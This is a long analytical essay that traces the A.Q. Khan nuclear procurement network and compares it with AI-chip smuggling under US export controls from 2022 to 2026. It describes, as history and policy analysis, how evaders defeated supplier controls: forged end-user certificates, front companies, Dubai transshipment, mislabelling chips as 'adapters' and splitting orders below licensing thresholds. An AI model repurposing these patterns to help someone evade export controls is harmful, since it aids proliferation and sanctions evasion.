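# Illicit procurement networks, from A.Q. Khan to GPU smuggling

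## What supplier controls are and what they try to stop

Supplier controls are rules that countries making a sensitive good use to restrict who may buy it. Governments have long applied them to nuclear equipment, and since 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips that train artificial intelligence. If only a few countries can make a good, and all of them refuse to sell it, a buyer must build an industry from scratch or go without. Some buyers instead evade the controls through an illicit procurement network, a set of buyers, middlemen, suppliers and shippers that obtains controlled goods by hiding who will use them, where or for what.

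The most notorious of these networks ran from the 1970s to 2003 under Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, recount how Khan copied centrifuge blueprints while working in the Netherlands for Urenco, a British, German and Dutch enrichment consortium, and then used his European contacts to build Pakistan's enrichment plant. He later confessed to selling the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Since 2025, US prosecutors have brought several cases over Nvidia chips that allegedly went to China without permission. Centrifuges and graphics processors have almost nothing in common, but both sets of buyers had to get past much the same paperwork, which is easiest to follow in an honest sale.

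### One lawful export, from order to delivery

Suppose a Malaysian company orders fifty servers full of AI chips from a builder in California. Such a sale has needed a US licence since November 2026. An AI chip is a processor, usually an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU), that developers use in large numbers to train and run AI models. It is a dual-use good, meaning it has ordinary uses and weapons-related or otherwise restricted ones.

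Supplier controls start with the control list, an official list of goods that need an export licence, defined by their technical specifications. US exporters generally classify their own products, so classification works only if the seller measures and describes them honestly, and false labelling is easy. In Operation Gatekeeper, which the US Justice Department announced in December 2025, prosecutors allege that smugglers rebranded controlled chips and declared them as "adapters", according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. One defendant had already pleaded guilty when the operation was announced.

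Whether the builder needs a licence depends on the good's classification, destination, end use and end user. The end user is the person or organisation that will finally use the good, and may be neither the buyer nor the receiver of the shipment. Governments supplement the list with a catch-all control, which requires a licence for an unlisted good when the exporter knows of a forbidden end use or is told of one by the authorities.

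The buyer then signs an end-user statement that lists who will use the servers, where, and for what. Every later step relies on this statement, which is worthless if the buyer is a front company posing as the real buyer or end user to conceal another. Khan's suppliers forged these documents. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, describe workshops that used false end-user certificates to send centrifuge parts to Dubai, where associates repackaged them for Libya.

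Sellers must also ask further questions before shipping an order that has a suspicious feature, known as a red flag. US guidance forbids exporters to "self-blind" by avoiding awkward information. But the seller may not deal directly with the user. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Super Micro or Dell, and some from resellers that buy through distributors. There are only a few major distributors but many small resellers around the world. Nvidia is responsible for a reseller's actions only if it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips.

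The licence application goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports and enforces the rules. Its officers mostly see documents, so a sound decision depends on the application being accurate.

Once the builder has the licence, it or its freight forwarder files the shipment details electronically before export and receives a transaction number as proof. An air waybill or bill of lading accompanies the cargo and lists its contents and the parties. Customs officers can compare these records with the licence, but a match proves only that the documents agree. Someone has to open a crate to check whether they are accurate. The cargo may also pass through a third country on the way to its destination. This is called transshipment, and it is lawful unless someone uses it to hide the destination.

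Diversion means moving goods to a user, place or use other than the one authorised, and it can begin the day after delivery. The destination warehouse may log the arrival of servers, and the count may match the manifest, but the log cannot show where the servers will be a month later. Avellar and Grunewald compare ten ways of verifying chip exports and rate document checks "low" for effectiveness, useful mainly against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication. That rating seems right, because nearly every document in the chain comes from someone who gains if the sale goes through.

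### What the buyers are trying to build

A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that enriches uranium by raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. Operators feed in uranium hexafluoride gas, the spin presses the heavier isotope harder against the wall, and they draw off gas that is slightly richer in uranium-235. Wood and colleagues give a typical separation factor of 1.2 to 1.5, which means the ratio of uranium-235 to the heavier isotope is 1.2 to 1.5 times as high in the product stream as in the waste stream. Because each machine enriches the gas so little, engineers connect them in a cascade. With first-generation machines, the gas must pass through 30 to 40 stages in series to reach weapons levels. Each machine handles only milligrams of gas per second, so engineers also run many side by side, and a weapons programme needs thousands of machines.

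Gas centrifuges are hard to make because their output rises steeply with rotor speed, so the rotor must spin very fast without breaking apart. Pakistan's first widely used model, the P1, had an aluminium rotor, while the faster P2 used maraging steel, an unusually strong alloy. Albright and Hinderstein count roughly a hundred different components in each machine. Libya told inspectors that it had ordered 10,000 P2s, which comes to about a million parts. Ordering so many parts gave enforcers many chances to notice something, but it also let Khan's middlemen divide the work among so many workshops that each could make its part without knowing what it was for.

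Buyers of AI chips need a much simpler set of goods than buyers of centrifuge parts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that large-scale AI often requires thousands of specialised chips in a single cluster, housed in a large data centre. The chips are identical, mass-produced and usually delivered already mounted in servers, so the buyer needs no blueprints or machine shop. A single diverted crate of servers is also useful on its own, whereas half the parts of a centrifuge cannot enrich uranium.

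A centrifuge plant is much harder to detect than a big data centre. It draws about as much power per square metre as a food services facility, and according to Wood and colleagues, it leaks so little gas that nobody can detect the gas from more than a few kilometres away. Outsiders may never find the plant, which is much of the case for stopping the parts from reaching it. A big data centre is conspicuous, and Sastry and colleagues list detectability among the reasons to regulate computing power. But the building looks the same whether or not its chips arrived lawfully.

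### A treaty for one, American law for the other

Nuclear controls are based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and exporters of specialised nuclear equipment must insist on international inspection. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporting states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common control lists and write them into their own laws. Membership is voluntary and the lists had gaps, as Britain discovered in 1978 over the sale of inverters to Pakistan. Inverters supply the high-frequency current that centrifuge motors need. Albright and Hinderstein argue that Khan's network thrived on this arrangement by recruiting suppliers inside member countries and selling to governments that held the group's rules in contempt.

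The Security Council did not oblige every state to maintain export controls and make private proliferation a crime until Resolution 1540 in 2004, after Khan's network had been exposed. A year earlier, a group of governments had started the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), a voluntary arrangement to help each other interdict (stop, search or seize in transit) shipments related to weapons of mass destruction.

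Centrifuges are the cheapest way to make reactor fuel, so an outright ban was never an option. But Wood and colleagues point out that a plant sized for one commercial reactor could produce enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year, so the law has to distinguish legitimate users from illegitimate ones.

AI chips pose the same sorting problem, but the treaty doesn't cover them. The controls are mainly American, imposed under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and BIS regulations. Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips, but the United States claims authority over foreign-made products that depend on US technology, and over later resales between foreigners. Japan and the Netherlands, both US allies, have given partial help by restricting exports of some chip-making machines. But no group of states coordinates controls on AI chips as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does for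 centrifuges, and US investigators usually need the local government's help in a third country.

### The US chip rules, 2022 to 2026

A country that imposes controls alone can change them quickly, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has done so often. On 7 October 2022, it released its first broad controls on advanced computing chips and the equipment that makes them, aimed at China, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia responded with versions that fell just under the limits. In October 2023, BIS changed the technical thresholds to cover those versions and added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to its Entity List of foreign parties subject to licence requirements, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reported.

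In a less noticed change that November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for any buyer whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, was in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. The rule applied wherever the buyer itself was located. BIS evidently thought exporters had missed this, because it restated the rule in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

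The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. This "diffusion rule" would have sorted the world into tiers for chip licensing and controlled the weights, or learned parameters, of some advanced AI models. Industry and allies protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the rule was never enforced.

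The United States then loosened its controls. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell line but far stronger than anything China could lawfully import before. On 13 January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Among the conditions in the Federal Register text, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that goes to US customers. The chips must also pass through a US testing laboratory, which exposes them to a 25 percent tariff. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) doubts that anyone can verify end use once the chips are inside China, and the certificates alone seem unlikely to settle that.

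Trade under this policy has stopped and started. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that House committee records show approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped". Beijing also issues import licences, and James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200s arrived under them only in August. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter, but had stopped shipping them by November. Blackwell chips stayed off limits throughout.

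The rule in force in December 2026 took effect on 19 November and mainly targets the rental of computing power. A Chinese company that cannot import chips can still lease time on them in someone else's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence when the exporter knows that the chips will give companies from Macau or the embargoed countries a significant volume of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly 750 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

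The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion unusually likely. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter licensing. The rule also formally repeals the diffusion rule, which was abandoned eighteen months earlier.

The table below compares centrifuge parts with chips. The value per kilogram for chips is a rough estimate, based on an eight-chip H200 server that weighs about 130 kilograms and sells for about $300,000. There is no comparable figure for centrifuge parts because Khan's customers bought parts, drawings and advice as a package.

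| | Centrifuge parts | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number of makers | Many capable workshops; about half a dozen key ones for Libya's order | A few designers, with Nvidia far ahead; most fabrication in Taiwan |
| Custom-made or mass-produced | Mostly custom-made to drawings | Mass-produced and identical |
| Value per kilogram | No reliable figure; varies widely by part | Above $2,000 as a complete server |
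| Quantity needed | Thousands of machines, about 100 different parts in each | Thousands of chips for a large cluster; smaller lots are still useful |
| Lawful civilian demand | Reactor fuel, from a small number of enrichment plants | Very large: cloud computing, business and research worldwide |

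## How the A.Q. Khan network was organised

The Khan network began as the purchasing arm of a government weapons programme. Pakistan's industry could not make centrifuges in the 1970s, so Khan bought the parts abroad. By the time he had centrifuge technology to sell, he already knew which suppliers could make which parts. Several of them worked on both the purchases for Pakistan's programme and his sales to others.

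### Buying for Pakistan

In May 1972, Khan joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that was a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. Within a week he was visiting the partner's enrichment plant at Almelo. He had no official clearance, but his employers consented, according to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005). In September 1974, four months after India's nuclear test, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Later that year the Dutch asked him to translate two German centrifuge designs, and he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days.

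When Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975, he took the copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. The contacts were probably as useful as the blueprints, because Pakistan had few workshops that could have followed them. Buying had already begun. In August 1975, S.A. Butt, a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company about inverters.

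In July 1976, Bhutto gave Khan control of enrichment and his own laboratory, later renamed the A.Q. Khan Research Laboratories (KRL). The laboratory first enriched uranium in April 1978. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of nuclear espionage in 1983, but he won an appeal two years later because he had never received a proper summons.

One of the more detailed accounts of how the buying worked comes from Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), Pakistan's military intelligence service, and should be read with some care. Khan passed it to Simon Henderson, a British journalist, and Fox News later published it as *The A.Q. Khan report by Pakistan ISI*. *AQ Khan Documents* (2011), on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk, presumes that the ISI wrote the account for foreign governments that could not question Khan, and finds its omissions revealing. But the account is fairly frank about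 the buying years, perhaps because Pakistan was never very embarrassed by them.

According to the ISI, Pakistan set up cover companies at home and in at least eight other places, including Kuwait, Singapore, Luxembourg and Switzerland. It sent production drawings of every centrifuge part to firms in Western Europe and ordered the parts by the thousand. Dubai became the main operating centre because it had no customs formalities and no restrictions on moving money. Suppliers flew in so often to discuss orders that Khan's people rented a flat there. They kept nearly a full set of drawings in it to avoid carrying them back and forth.

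### From buyer to seller

In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan's programme needed. Pakistan was also moving from the P1 centrifuge to the faster P2, which left him with a stock of old P1s. Western intelligence services had watched his purchases for years but, according to Laufer, missed the change completely because they assumed everything he bought was for Pakistan. The mistake was understandable, since an order for parts looks the same whether the buyer plans to use them or resell them.

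Khan's laboratory began publishing technical papers on centrifuges in 1987, with details that the United States and Europe would have classified. In *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, Albright and Hinderstein (2006) suggest that the papers also served as advertising.

Iran was the first major customer. It received centrifuge designs and sample machines after an offer in 1987, and bought more equipment in the mid-1990s. B.S.A. Tahir, Khan's organiser in Dubai, told Malaysian police that in 1994 or 1995 Khan asked him to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. Tahir shipped them on from Dubai aboard an Iranian company's merchant ship. The Iranians paid about $3 million in UAE dirhams, delivered as cash in two briefcases to the flat where Khan stayed when he visited Dubai.

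The story depends on Tahir's statement, as summarised in a press release by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), and Tahir was under investigation when he gave it. The ISI text says the Iranians paid a different sum, $5 million, to Tahir's uncle Farooq for help in getting drawings. These may be two payments or two versions of one. Laufer lists the goods as parts for the newer P2, but Albright and Hinderstein identify them as P1s, which fits better with Tahir's description of used machines.

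In their earlier article, Albright and Hinderstein estimated that Iran bought 500 P1 centrifuges in the mid-1990s, some of them retired from Pakistan's own plant. If those were the machines in the containers, Iran paid about $6,000 for each. Together, the 500 could make roughly a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in a year. Iran probably gained more from having a working design to copy.

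Iraq turned down an offer of nuclear weapons help made in Khan's name. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a man who said he represented Khan offered Iraqi intelligence a bomb design and help with enrichment. Any materials from Europe would come through a company that Khan owned in Dubai. The Iraqis suspected a sting and asked for a sample, but they later told inspectors that they never received one.

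The evidence on North Korea is thinner. Pakistan began cooperating with it on missiles in 1992, and Khan visited at least 13 times. Many investigators suspect that he bartered centrifuge technology for missile technology. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary from a British defence think tank, puts the delivery at around two dozen centrifuges and some measuring equipment in about 2000. The delivery was small but enough to study and copy.

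### Tahir, the engineers and the workshops

Khan and his laboratory, KRL, supplied the designs, the old machines and the reputation. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, handled the deliveries and much of the money. He took over his family's Dubai trading company when his father died in 1985. He then won contracts to sell air conditioners to KRL, and through them got to know Khan and his European suppliers. By the late 1990s he was going with Khan to meetings with the Libyans in Istanbul, Casablanca and Dubai.

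Most of the engineers had sold to Pakistan in the 1980s. Gotthard Lerch, a German, had worked for the vacuum equipment maker Leybold Heraeus and acknowledged supplying Pakistan with pumps. Malaysian police also named Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss mechanical engineer; his son Urs; and Peter Griffin, a British businessman. Two Turkish engineers, Selim Alguadis and Gunes Cire, allegedly supplied electrical equipment, aluminium castings and a dynamo. Some ties were older. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rogues' gallery* (2006) lists Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman who had studied with Khan at Delft, among the suspected members.

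These men made little themselves. They found workshops, supplied drawings and machine tools, and arranged for the parts to reach Dubai. Turkish workshops made the motors and inverters, using components from Europe and elsewhere, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*. A Malaysian factory, SCOPE, made stationary aluminium parts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) that it had traced Libya's equipment to entities in 13 countries, including Japan, Spain, South Korea and Liechtenstein.

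Malaysian police thought some suppliers knew what the parts were for. Others plausibly did not, since many of the parts resemble equipment for oil drilling or water treatment. The network did not depend on every supplier being ignorant. The South African workshop owner, for example, had a very good idea of what he was building.

### Tradefin's two-storey pipework

In late 1999, Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer living near Johannesburg, had dinner in Dubai with Lerch and Tahir. Tahir asked whether Wisser's company could make "certain pipe work systems" for an unnamed client. The company could not, but Tahir offered Wisser a finder's fee that came to $1 million, and Wisser was going through an expensive divorce. The Los Angeles Times article *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reconstructs the deal from court papers and police interviews, including Wisser's.

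Wisser brought in Johan Meyer, whom he knew from South Africa's former nuclear weapons programme. Meyer owned Tradefin, an engineering workshop at Vanderbijlpark. Tahir claimed the pipes were for a refinery in the Emirates. Wisser later told police he "couldn't quite believe it, but left it at that". Tahir refused to meet Meyer and had Wisser pass on payment requests by telephone.

Over the next three years Tradefin built a two-storey steel system to feed uranium hexafluoride into centrifuges and collect the enriched gas. The drawings from Pakistan were so bad that Meyer called the pile "the beast", and Wisser lent him a colleague, Daniel Geiges, to redraw them. The system stood in an open part of the factory where any visitor could see it. Meyer's lawyer said Meyer knew it was for enriching uranium but not where.

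In May 2003, two men who said they were Egyptian but were probably Libyan came to test the Tradefin system. An earlier IAEA report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004), records that Libyan engineers studied supporting equipment for their centrifuge plant during a visit to "another African country". The IAEA describes a complete set of equipment for 10,000 centrifuges, while the Los Angeles Times gives the system's capacity as 1,000, so Tradefin may have built only part of the set. After the test, workers took the system apart and packed it into 11 freight containers in the order they would need to be opened. A South African official valued the 200 tons of equipment at about $33 million. The shipping instructions never came, and police found the containers in September 2004.

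The network had also hoped that Tradefin would make rotors. In late 2000 a Dubai company, Gulf Technical Industries, sent Tradefin a specialised lathe for the job. Meyer could not get the right steel in South Africa, and a year later he sent the lathe back. American officials eventually found it in Libya.

Wisser first said he thought the pipework was for water purification. In 2007 he pleaded guilty, and the charges listed by South Africa's National Prosecuting Authority (2007) include work he did before the Libya deal. He admitted making three autoclaves for Pakistan in 1994 and 1995 and exporting them. Enrichment plants use these heated vessels to turn solid uranium hexafluoride into gas. He also admitted forging order forms to get Leybold Heraeus vacuum equipment. He was therefore supplying Pakistan's own programme about four years before the dinner in Dubai. This is about as direct a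 link between Khan's buying and his selling as anyone has proved in court.

### What Libya ordered and what it got

Libya at first told inspectors that its dealings with the network began in 1995. In 2007 members of the network contradicted this to the IAEA, and Libya revised its account. Khan had met a senior Libyan official in January 1984 and offered him centrifuge technology, but Libya decided that it lacked the people and industry to use it. A second round of talks, from 1989 to 1991, produced some drawings and parts, and Libya felt it had overpaid. The UN embargo of 1992 then disrupted the dealings. Much of Libya's equipment stayed in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists saw some of it and, by their own account, received some.

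Contacts resumed in 1995. Libya received its first complete P1s in 1997 and two sample P2s in September 2000. It then ordered 5,000 P2s and later doubled the order to 10,000. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that a plant of that size could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for more than ten weapons a year. The table shows how much of the order had been filled when Libya gave up its programme in December 2003. The figures come from the IAEA, except for the faulty sample, which Albright and Hinderstein describe, and the South African pipework.

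| Item | Agreed or ordered | Position at the end of 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 centrifuges | 20 complete, plus parts for 200 | Arrived, but the parts for the 200 lacked rotors and magnets |
| P2 centrifuges | 10,000, about a million parts | Two samples, one of them unfit for use with uranium gas; many stationary parts; no rotors |
| Feed and withdrawal equipment for the P2 plant | Full set | Pipework still in containers in South Africa |
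| Uranium hexafluoride | 20 tonnes | About 2 tonnes in three cylinders |
| Machine Shop 1001 | Complete workshop | Much of the equipment in Libya |
| Weapon design | No published terms | Documents in Libya since late 2001 or early 2002 |

The missing rotors mattered more than the parts that got through, because without rotors Libya had only casings and fittings. When inspectors arrived in January 2004, they found the P2 parts in unopened boxes.

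The network may have planned to get the missing rotors from Machine Shop 1001, a workshop at Janzour, outside Tripoli, where Libya would make centrifuge parts itself. Tahir told police that the workshop was meant to make parts that Libya could not obtain abroad. Albright and Hinderstein describe a more modest plan, in which it would make spares and extra machines after the network had delivered the first 10,000, but they add that it might have had to take over any part that the network failed to make. Rotors are the most likely such part, given where Tradefin's lathe ended up.

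The tools came mostly from or through Spain and Italy and were shipped via Dubai. They were not necessarily on the nuclear control lists, because the network supplied detailed manufacturing instructions for almost every part, so fairly ordinary machines could make them. Tahir alleged that Griffin drew up the plans, supplied a lathe and an Italian furnace, and twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain for training. Griffin and his son Paul, who ran Gulf Technical Industries, denied any dealings with Libya or nuclear equipment.

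Libya was also short of gas to feed the machines. By a rough calculation, two tonnes of natural uranium hexafluoride would yield about six kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, roughly a quarter of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Even the full 20 tonnes would have supplied so large a plant for only a few months. Libya owned more than 2,000 tonnes of uranium concentrate but had no equipment to convert it into the gas.

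Nobody has publicly established where the two tonnes of gas came from. Tahir said Khan told him it was flown from Pakistan to Libya. US and IAEA officials strongly suspected that it came from North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission*. By 2008 the IAEA had traced the cylinders' route, but had found no match when it compared the impurities in the gas with historical samples.

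The weapon design alarmed inspectors more than anything else in the package. It appears to be for a Chinese warhead tested in 1966, and it included handwritten English notes from lectures by Chinese experts and nearly all the drawings. Libya reportedly handed the papers over in two plastic shopping bags from a Pakistani clothing shop. Libya said it had never assessed them, which the IAEA called "surprising" given the effort it was putting into enrichment. The agency later found that members of the network held more weapons information, some of it on computers.

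The price of Libya's purchases from the network is usually given as $100 million, but that figure is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times describes it as the value of the technology that Khan and his associates sold to Libya over ten years. Laufer says that Khan reportedly received more than that from Libya alone. RUSI repeats a story from George Tenet, then director of the CIA, that the agency also believed the price was $100 million, but when the Americans put this to the Libyans, they said they had thought it was $200 million. The ISI text acknowledges only $5 million.

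The two larger figures could both be right if Libya agreed to pay $200 million and had paid about half when the deal collapsed, but none of these accounts includes this explanation. Libya gave the IAEA detailed information about its payments, but the 2008 report contains no total. Whatever the sum, Libya got poor value, because some of the goods were so bad that Khan had to send replacements.

### Did anyone run it?

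Tahir told Malaysian police that Khan's operation was "a loose network, without a rigid hierarchy", with no head and no deputy head. Others called Tahir the deputy, so he had a motive to say this, but some evidence supports him. The engineers owned their own companies and chose their own subcontractors. Wisser found Meyer without any help from Khan. Lerch allegedly failed to deliver pipes for Machine Shop 1001 that Libya had already paid for, which would be unusual in a disciplined organisation. According to the ISI text, Iranians and Libyans also went directly to European suppliers.

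Albright and Hinderstein report that investigators identified Tahir as the "chief organizer" and "money man" for the sales to Iran and Libya. In South Africa, he commissioned and paid for the work and obtained the drawings, but the man doing the work was not allowed to meet him. According to a US embassy cable published by Scoop as *AQ Khan Trial*, Wisser acknowledged in his guilty plea that he had worked with Khan, Tahir and Lerch.

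The IAEA concluded that the centrifuge know-how came from a single source, and that intermediaries coordinated deliveries and subcontracted the manufacturing. It had interviewed several members of the network and seen payment and shipping records, so its account deserves more weight than Tahir's. Both descriptions sound right because Khan controlled the designs, Tahir controlled much of the money and the route through Dubai, and the rest was mostly ordinary contracting between people who had known each other for years.

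Enforcers could do the network little harm by closing a workshop, because it could find another. Tahir, for example, first planned to make his aluminium parts in Turkey with Cire, then changed his mind and went to Malaysia. Khan and Tahir were much harder to replace than a workshop. The drawings were easier to replace than the two men, because by the end much of the sensitive information was in electronic form, and the IAEA could not know how many copies existed.

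### How much the Pakistani state knew

Nobody seriously disputes that the buying was Pakistani state policy, but whether the selling was too is disputed. In February 2004 Khan said on Pakistani television that he had started the transfers himself, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him soon afterwards. Pakistan has long maintained that he acted alone, according to The National's *Pakistan's father of the atomic bomb criticised military in a letter to his wife*.

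Khan gave a different account in private and, later, in public. In a December 2003 letter, published as *A letter written by A.Q. Khan to his wife*, he told her to take a tough stand if the government moved against him, and listed what he had done for the government. The list included a centrifuge plant in China, for which he said Pakistan had sent 135 planeloads of equipment. By 2012 he was telling Henderson, in *A.Q. Khan Speaks to Foreign Policy*, that he had only followed government orders.

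Khan's own account is weak evidence. The Institute for Science and International Security, Albright's research group, argues in *The Price of Getting Documents from A.Q. Khan* that he wrote his 2004 statement under intense pressure to shift the blame and had a long history of shading the truth. So it makes sense to look for evidence that does not depend on him, and to consider each customer separately, because the answer may differ.

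There is a fair case that senior officials approved at least the early help to Iran. Tertrais's *Khan's Nuclear Exports* (2008) describes limited cooperation from 1986 to 1988 that the military ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, probably approved, and gives a central role to General Mirza Aslam Beg, who became army chief in 1988. According to the ISI text, which goes further, Beg wanted nuclear cooperation in return for Iranian money for the defence budget, and General Imtiaz Ali, the prime minister's defence adviser, approved giving Iran drawings and components. This is very hard to reconcile with the official line. Khan gave the text to Henderson, which is a reason for caution, but Arms Control Wonk treats it as a genuine ISI product.

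Khan claimed that he had passed more than $3 million from North Korea to senior Pakistani officers, and produced a letter dated 1998, apparently from a North Korean official, to support this. Foreign Policy Blogs' *Did He or Didn't He?* (2011) summarises the Washington Post's report on the letter. In a July post, Arms Control Wonk (2011) questioned whether the letter was genuine, and noted that it supported Khan's case and flattered him. Jehangir Karamat, the army chief who Khan said knew of the deal, denied any knowledge of it.

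Even without the letter, North Korea is the customer the Pakistani state is most likely to have known about. Military officers from KRL travelled there with Khan, and defence ministry programmes were exempt from the normal export controls. Pakistan was also receiving missile technology, and it had good reason to prefer barter because it was short of foreign currency in 1996. Albright and Hinderstein also think the government was more likely to have known about or approved this trade than the others.

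The case for Pakistani government involvement is weakest for Libya. Private firms outside Pakistan were making nearly all the parts for the 10,000 centrifuges, so Khan needed little from the government beyond being left alone, and it may have done that. Musharraf admitted that suspicions of proliferation were a critical factor in removing Khan from KRL in March 2001. The government therefore at least suspected Khan but failed to stop his network, which went on supplying Libya until late 2003.

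Analysts disagree about how closely the network was tied to the Pakistani state. MacCalman (2016), in *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network*, treats it as a non-state actor that sold a complete weapons programme. Weiss, in *Spreading the Bomb for Profit*, sees "considerable evidence" that the highest levels of the Pakistani government approved it. Tertrais (2007), in *Not a 'Wal-Mart', but an 'Imports-Exports Enterprise'*, takes a middle position. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, had called the network a Wal-Mart of proliferation, but Tertrais describes it as a "privatized subsidiary" of the state's own purchasing network. This description seems closest to the evidence because it allows for officials having approved some sales, profited from others and perhaps been unaware of others still.

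Better evidence would have to come from Pakistan. The government let the IAEA send Khan written questions but refused to let foreign investigators interview him or the other detainees. By mid-2006 it had declared the case closed. *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case* (Mishra, 2006) calls this a possible "hasty burial". Khan died in 2021, and no foreign investigator is publicly known to have questioned him in person.

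## Deciding which goods need a licence when orders can be split

Khan's middlemen spread their orders over so many workshops that few looked alarming. Officials who write export controls can make splitting orders easier or harder through their decisions about which goods need a licence. They choose which items to list and the technical performance at which a listing begins, and sometimes they set a quantity below which no licence is required.

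If officials set these limits low, they overload the licensing office and burden thousands of honest exporters. If they set them high, a buyer can split an order so that each part stays below the limit. He can buy small lots from several sellers, buy the unlisted inputs of a listed item, or choose a model slightly too weak for the list. Ordinary companies do all of this too, usually because of price or stock, so an official can infer almost nothing from a small order alone.

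### The Emerson inverters

Britain was first warned in 1975 about inverters, which drive centrifuges but also run plenty of ordinary machinery. By early September that year, Pakistani buyers had approached Emerson, an American electrical company with a factory in Swindon. The Dutch raised this in October, on the sidelines of a meeting of Urenco's security working party, and nobody proposed further action.

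A later letter from Britain's Department of Energy, filed as *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077*, gives the reasons. The inverter model was unclassified, so the inquiry did not point to a security breach in Holland. Inverters had many uses outside the nuclear field, and Pakistan did not yet count as a "sensitive" country. All of this was reasonable at the time, but there had been a breach in Holland. Khan had already spent his 16 days with the German centrifuge designs, and he left for Pakistan two months after the meeting.

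Emerson sent some small shipments to Rawalpindi in 1977. In March 1978 its British managing director, E.S. Harris, told the Department of Energy that he had received a much larger inquiry, for £2 million of inverters. *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia* (Craig, 2014) uses government files to reconstruct what followed. The inquiry came from Weargate, a purchasing agent for the Pakistani government. The Pakistanis said the inverters were for a textile mill, but Harris thought they were very like the ones in Britain's centrifuge plant at Capenhurst. He had raised similar suspicions before.

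Kit Burdess, a diplomat at the British embassy in Islamabad, knew the mill. It had no means of spinning cloth and made its products from materials manufactured elsewhere in Pakistan. By April 1978 the government therefore had three reasons for suspicion: the seller distrusted his own customer, the cover story didn't hold up, and British nuclear and defence experts thought enrichment was the likely use.

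Britain had no law against Emerson selling inverters to Pakistan. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had agreed on a "trigger list" of nuclear goods, so called because exporting them triggered a demand for international inspection. The list covered only specifically nuclear items, which excluded inverters that could also run a factory. British officials agreed to align their own control order with the trigger list, according to *Pages 171-180 from FCO 372113*, but that change would not cover the inverters either. In July a Labour MP, Frank Allaun, asked whether the trade secretary had approved Emerson's sales to Pakistan. The minister replied that he had not, and that the goods would have needed a licence only if they had been on the control order.

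Without a legal ban, officials had no good options. They considered asking Pakistan for an assurance about end use, but David Hannay, who ran the Foreign Office's energy department, expected the Pakistanis to deny that the inverters were for a bomb. Britain would then have to allow the export or call them liars. The Americans doubted the evidence and were preoccupied with a plutonium plant that France had agreed to sell to Pakistan. Burdess worried that stopping the order would only teach the buyers to hide better.

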